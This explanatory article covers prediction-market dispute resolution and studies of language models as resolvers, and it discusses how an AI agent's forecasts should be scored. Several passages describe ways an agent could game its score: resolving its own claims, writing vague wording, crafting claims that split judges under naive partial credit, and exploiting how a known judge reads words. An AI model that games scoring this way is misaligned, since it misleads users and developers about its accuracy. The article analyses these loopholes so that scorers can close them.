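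Someone who honestly reads the rules as favoring "no" will bet on "no" and then vote for it, so a vote that matches a bet doesn't prove that the bet influenced the vote. Other traders can't tell this voter from a dishonest one. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that people with large positions in ambiguous markets are "generally treated with suspicion". An AI agent that resolves its own claims has the same conflict of interest, because its verdicts determine its score.

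### Whether better drafting would prevent disputes

Traders often respond to a disputed outcome by asking for clearer rules. If unclear rules caused most disputes, a careful reader should be able to spot the risky markets in advance. In April 2026, Wen, Zhou and Huang tested this in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* They collected 558 disputed Polymarket events, with about $972 million in total trading volume, and used nine as examples in the prompt. They mixed the other 549 with 549 undisputed events and asked four language models to identify the disputed ones from the rules and dates alone.

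The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, and the worst, GPT-4o, was right 40% of the time. Guessing would get 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that wording isn't decisive and that disputes arise mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports and late official confirmation.

Clear drafting could halve the risk of a dispute even if disputes were hard to predict from the text, so the result is only limited evidence against good drafting. Suppose half of all markets have unclear rules, and that these are twice as likely to end in a dispute. Two thirds of disputed markets then have unclear rules, compared with about half of undisputed ones. A reader who predicted disputes in exactly the markets with unclear rules would be right only 58% of the time on a test with equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets. The experiment also didn't measure outside events, so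 it can't show that they cause most disputes.

A larger study, *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (October 2026), did find a link between a contract's text and disputes. It counted 1,634 disputes in 529,408 markets, or 0.31%. The rate was 0.08% for markets that used an automatic price feed and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. It was highest, at 3.79%, for markets that relied on entertainment-industry sources such as box-office trackers, though this figure rests on only 18 disputes. Each additional grade level of reading difficulty in the rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute.

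The study also found that markets with rules for unusual cases were more likely to be disputed, probably because writers add such rules when they expect trouble. Among these markets, those whose rules covered more cases had fewer disputes. These are correlations, and subjects that are easy to describe may also be easy to resolve. But the two studies suggest that careful drafting can reduce disputes without eliminating them. Rules can't stop someone from proposing an outcome too early, and as Astral Codex Ten puts it, "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand."

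### Clarifications after trading begins

When an unforeseen case comes up, the question's writer can add a rule. Nechepurenko found 1,549 such clarifications, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 Polymarket questions. He compared the timing of each one with the formal requests for an outcome. Polymarket makes the first request when it sets up a question and may make another after a challenge. In 83% of the 1,711 resulting pairs, the clarification came after the request but before anyone had proposed an outcome, so people could already have been trading on the original wording. Nechepurenko stresses that the data don't show that clarifications cause disputes.

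A late clarification can look like a rule change. In June 2026, Polymarket added a note to a market on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* quotes a trader who argued that Polymarket had changed the rules and left voters no choice but to follow them.

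The same problem can distort an agent's calibration record. Suppose an agent says on Monday that there is an 85% chance that all 200 tables will match on row counts. On Thursday the user decides that the tables' checksums must match too. If any differ, the agent gets a Brier score of 0.72 for an event it never forecast. The scorer should keep the dated versions of the criteria, score Monday's forecast by Monday's version, and ask for a new forecast under the new one. If Monday's version was too vague to apply, only the new forecast can be scored fairly.

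### AI models as resolvers

Language models were much better at settling disputes than at predicting them. Wen and colleagues gave five models web access and asked them to rule on the 259 disputed events that had a final outcome, running each model three times and taking its majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the final outcome in 90% of cases, while the weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, agreed in 71%.

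A model can match the final outcome and still be wrong, as a model that agreed with the vote on the mineral deal would have been. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the final decision, but if the search tool didn't enforce this, some models may have found the decision itself.

A panel of models could correct one model's mistakes, but only if the others don't share them. Kota (2026) tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions in May 2026 in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. Three models received the same web sources for each question and had to answer yes or no. Two were DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Kota identifies the third as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. Kota counted an answer as right if it matched Kalshi's own resolution.

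| Resolver | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Single models | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Majority of three | 82.9% |
| Majority, weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
| Three models after a debate | 76.1% |

If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and Llama was wrong in 77% of the cases where DeepSeek was wrong. For example, all three models were wrong about whether the S&P 500 stock index had gone above 6,699.99 by the start of 2026. It had, but all ten sources were old forecasts, and the models answered no because they saw no report of it.

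Kota attributes the poor result after debate to models talking each other out of correct answers, but his figures don't support this as the main cause. Models changed their answers for the worse 45 times and for the better 43 times, so accuracy must have been almost as low before the debate, even though the first round used the same method as the independent panel. The experiment shows that debate didn't help, but it doesn't show that debate caused the drop.

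The majority answer was right 88% of the time when all three models agreed but only 58% of the time when they split, so disagreement was a useful warning. On the 47% of questions where the models agreed and their average confidence was above the median, they were right 98% of the time. Agreement alone was less reassuring, since more than half of the majority's wrong answers were unanimous.

### Ambiguity collapse

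Kota's test treats each question as having one right answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) instead examines terms with several legitimate meanings. "Ambiguity collapse" occurs when a model picks one of those meanings without the discussion through which people would normally settle it. In one example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library for books that state law prohibited for depicting "sex acts".

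People and institutions also choose between meanings, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. The same model may decide a huge number of cases. Its users tend to take a confident answer as final. And its answers usually lack the safeguards of a court or committee, which normally gives reasons under its own name and allows appeals. As a result, a model's answers can hide borderline cases, make a value judgment look neutral, and spread a single interpretation.

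This makes a model's consistency harder to interpret. Wen and colleagues tested Qwen Max on events that people had disputed, and it gave the same ruling in all three runs for 96% of them. Many of those disputes may have been about facts or timing, where a consistent answer can be correct. But if the question is whether Volodymyr Zelensky's dark jacket and trousers were a "suit", three identical answers show only that the model uses the word consistently, not that traders who used it differently were wrong.

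Scoring a claim as true or false forces someone to choose a meaning, which is a problem with human votes too. After voters rejected a claim that Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency, Lambur told DL News that they had found "no" to be "the least bad answer". Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a meaning. A resolver can still show the disagreement by listing the reasonable readings and giving a verdict on each. For "the migration is largely complete", it could report "true if counting tables, false if counting rows".

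### How each response affects vague writing

Suppose an agent gives a vague claim a 60% probability, and three of five judges later mark it true. The agent's score depends on what the scorer does about the disagreement:

| Response | Outcome | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel, majority decides | True | 0.16 |
| Panel, with the split reported | True, by 3 to 2 | 0.16 |
| Partial credit | 60% true | 0 |
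| Annulment | None | None |
| One judge, named in advance | True or false | 0.16 or 0.36 |

Panels give vague claims a score, but an agent can still gain from vagueness if the judges are generous. If there is an 85% chance that all 200 tables match, and a 97% chance that a panel accepts "largely complete", the vague wording cuts the agent's expected loss from 0.13 to 0.03. The panel could instead resolve real ambiguity against the agent, much as courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. A vague claim made with 90% confidence would count as false, and one made with 10% confidence would count as true. Agents would then have a strong reason to be clear, though the panel's verdicts would no longer be neutral.

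**Reporting the split** among judges doesn't change any one claim's score, but it lets readers see how often judges disagree about an agent's claims. A developer could train the agent to keep that rate low, but the agent might then avoid subjects on which people disagree for good reasons. The judges have to be varied and vote separately, because three similar models may agree on a claim that readers would disagree about.

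**Partial credit** is the most dangerous of the five if the scorer simply uses the share of judges as the outcome. An agent that reliably writes claims that divide the judges evenly, and gives each one 50%, gets a perfect score. The scorer can prevent this by scoring the forecast against each judge's verdict and averaging the results. If a share s of the judges mark the claim true and the agent says q, the result has the same form as the expected Brier loss, with s in place of the true probability:

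average loss = (q − s)² + s(1 − s)

The second term is a penalty for dividing the judges, and the agent can't avoid it by choosing a different q. In the example, the score is 0.24 instead of 0, and if the panel is evenly divided, the score is at least 0.25.

Annulling disputed claims lets vague ones escape scoring again, unless the scorer applies a default loss. It also gives an agent that was wrong a reason to argue that its wording was unclear.

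Naming the judge in advance stops either side from looking for a friendly one once the result is known. Even "largely complete" can then be scored, because the judge's ruling settles it, just as a maintainer's decision settles a forecast that they will accept a patch. But an agent that has learned how the judge uses "largely" can score well while misleading a user who understands the word differently. This is especially likely if the judge is another copy of the same model. The user could reduce the risk by having the judge rule on a few sample cases before the agent makes its forecast, such as whether 190 of 200 tables with half the rows missing counts as "largely complete".

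The user can also name a second resolver in advance for difficult cases. Under one of Kota's plans, models would settle a question only if they were unanimous and confident, and a person would decide the rest. In his test, a person would have had to decide 53% of the questions.
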